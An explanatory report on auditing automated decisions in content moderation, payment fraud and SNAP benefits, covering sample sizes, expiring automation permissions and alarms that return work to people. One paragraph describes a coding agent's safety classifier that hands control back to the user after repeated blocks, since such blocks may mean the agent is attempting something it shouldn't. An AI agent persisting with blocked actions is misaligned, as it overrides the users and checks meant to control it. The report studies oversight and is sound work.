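Auditors' mistakes also matter more when violations are rare. If they wrongly label one harmless item in 1,000 as a violation, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three false violations as well as the three real ones, and estimated recall will drop from 90% to 82%. A second reader can catch most of these errors with little extra work, because only the apparent violations need a second look.

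The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of their automated systems' "accuracy" but doesn't define the word. Wei, Zufall and Jia, in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, argue that accuracy should mean precision and recall. They accept that measuring recall by simple random sampling could be expensive enough to interfere disproportionately with a platform's right to conduct business. Their simulations show that sampling by risk cuts the cost, which weakens the case for leaving recall out of the reports.

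### How long an audit remains valid

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that past audits, even perfect ones, cannot guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how fast that rate can change. This is because the audit records would be the same whether today's unaudited decisions were all right or all wrong.

Deng therefore treats automation as a permission that expires unless fresh evidence renews it. Software may approve or block payments in a given range of scores only if:

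upper estimate of the audited error rate + (assumed daily rise × average age of the audits in days) ≤ limit

Everything else goes to an analyst. In one online payments example, the limit for wrongly approving fraud was 2%. Auditors had found 85 errors in 6,643 audits, which gave an upper estimate of 1.906% for the error rate. The audits were 15 days old on average. Assuming the error rate had not changed since then, the software could approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments, and 1.48% of those turned out to be fraudulent. If the organisation had instead assumed that the error rate could rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, this range of scores would have failed the test, though a narrower range might still have passed.

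This assumption greatly affects how much the software can handle. Over the whole test period, the software handled 84% of online payments when Deng allowed for no change, 71% with a daily rise of 0.01 points and 5% with a daily rise of 0.05 points. Current data can't show which figure is right, so someone has to choose one and defend the choice. In a stress test, assuming half the true rise led to unsafe permissions up to 61% of the time.

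Auditing also uses the reviewers that automation is supposed to free. Deng replayed the online payments with different audit rates:

| Payments audited | Payments that people had to review, including audits |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

With too few audits, the software lacked the evidence to take over more payments, and with too many, the audits became most of the work. The best rate was different for other kinds of transaction and when it took longer to learn the truth about a payment. Deng simulated the audits on historical data, so the 10% is not a recommendation for other organisations. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, still lists among its open questions how often to monitor AI systems and how to combine automated monitoring with human checks.

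Meta has promised to automate only where AI consistently does better than existing methods. A comparison made before automating is evidence about the software and posts of that time, so it too needs to be repeated as they change.

### What should bring people back

Before an organisation stops checking, it should decide what would make it start again. Once reviewers have moved to other work, managers have a reason to explain away a bad result.

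| Trigger | Response | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| More errors in random audits (drift) | Review the affected group of decisions | The auditors' standards may have changed |
| More reversals on appeal | Audit a random sample of similar decisions | A campaign or a clearer appeal form can also raise reversals |
| A new rule, model or language | Review until new audits are clean | Staff may overlook a small change |
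| Repeated blocks of one AI agent | Ask the user to decide | Harmful actions that the software allows don't count |

How quickly an audit reveals a problem depends on how common the errors are. Suppose staff re-read 400 removals a day, of which 40 are normally wrong, and raise an alarm if they find 58 or more errors. Chance alone would trigger the alarm about once a year, while a fault that doubled the error rate would almost certainly trigger it on the first day.

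Missed violations are much harder to monitor. A daily sample of 3,000 unflagged items normally contains about three missed violations, and an alarm set at nine would go off by chance once or twice a year. If missed violations doubled, that alarm would go off on only about one day in six. Pooling a week's samples and setting the alarm at 36 would catch the doubling nearly nine times in ten. To detect such a change reliably, the platform has to either wait a week or audit far more items each day.

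An alarm may also come from the audit itself. At Pinterest, the system alerts a member of staff when the weekly figure moves by more than chance would normally explain, typically 5% to 6.5% of its usual level. The software then labels the same items again, and experts examine those that most influenced the result before anyone accepts that violations have risen.

Checking should resume when the rules or the model change, even if the audit figures haven't. If a platform bans a new kind of advertisement, for example, a thousand clean audits under the old policy don't show that the software recognises it. The count of clean audits should restart from zero, but only for the decisions that the change affects.

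Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a trigger that works within a single task. After the classifier in auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Repeated blocks suggest either that the agent is attempting something it shouldn't or that the classifier has misinterpreted the task, and the user is best placed to know which. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions contain a block, so most users would rarely reach either limit. Users may pay more attention to a request that follows an unusual series of blocks than to the routine ones that testers approved without reading, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test this.

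Whatever triggers an alarm, the organisation needs people to respond to it. The hypothetical platform's 83 reviewers could not handle a million items, so an alarm should return items to them from one rule, language or range of scores at a time. Reid and colleagues recommend always reserving some decisions for people, to maintain their skills and provide training data. If the software chooses these decisions at random and hides its own answer from the reviewers, they can also serve as the audit sample.

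### What ordinary review adds to AI flags

A simulation of American food benefits shows what an organisation can lose if people check only what software flags. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) if overpayments and underpayments reach 6% of benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used federal records from 2024 to compare three ways of checking cases before payment. In 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia), errors started at or above the 6% limit.

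In the first method, a language model flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip, and reviewers check each flag. In the second, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and reviewers search the riskiest ones without being told where the error might be. In the third, reviewers check all the flags and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk. The table shows how many of the 27 each method could bring below 6%.

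| Method | Main assumptions | If AI recognises fewer kinds of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags alone | 19 | 14 |
| Risk-ranked review alone | 25 | 25 |
| AI flags, then ordinary review of unflagged cases | 26 | 25 |

Under the main assumptions, seven jurisdictions therefore got their error rates down to 6% only because reviewers also did ordinary checks of unflagged cases. The number rose to eleven when the AI recognised fewer kinds of error. The AI could not flag income from a job the applicant had never mentioned, because nothing in the file showed it. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of useful flags while the error rate was still above 6%. In California, the flags alone were enough, and risk-ranked review needed about ten times as much staff time to get the same result.

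The flags mainly saved money. Where both risk-ranked review and the combined method reached the target, risk-ranked review typically cost about seven times as much. Much of this gap comes from Chohlas-Wood's assumptions that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of an unflagged case takes ten minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. With an 80% success rate for those searches too, risk-ranked review cost 2.8 times as much.

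The District of Columbia narrowly missed the target because, in the combined method, reviewers checked only the flag in a flagged case, not the rest of the case. When Chohlas-Wood let them search the rest too, all 27 reached the target, though usually at a higher cost. A flag can therefore make a reviewer overlook a second error in the same file.

The simulation did not use a real AI to read case files, so the accuracy of one on them is unknown. The public records leave out households that were not entitled to any benefit, so the starting error rates were mostly too low and the target was easier to reach. The simulation also did not measure whether extra checks would delay payments or burden applicants with requests for documents.

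The study was possible only because states already audit a random sample of SNAP cases every month. Auditors interview the household again and collect new information, whether or not anything in the file looks wrong. This is how they find the undeclared jobs that a language model could not have found by reading the file.
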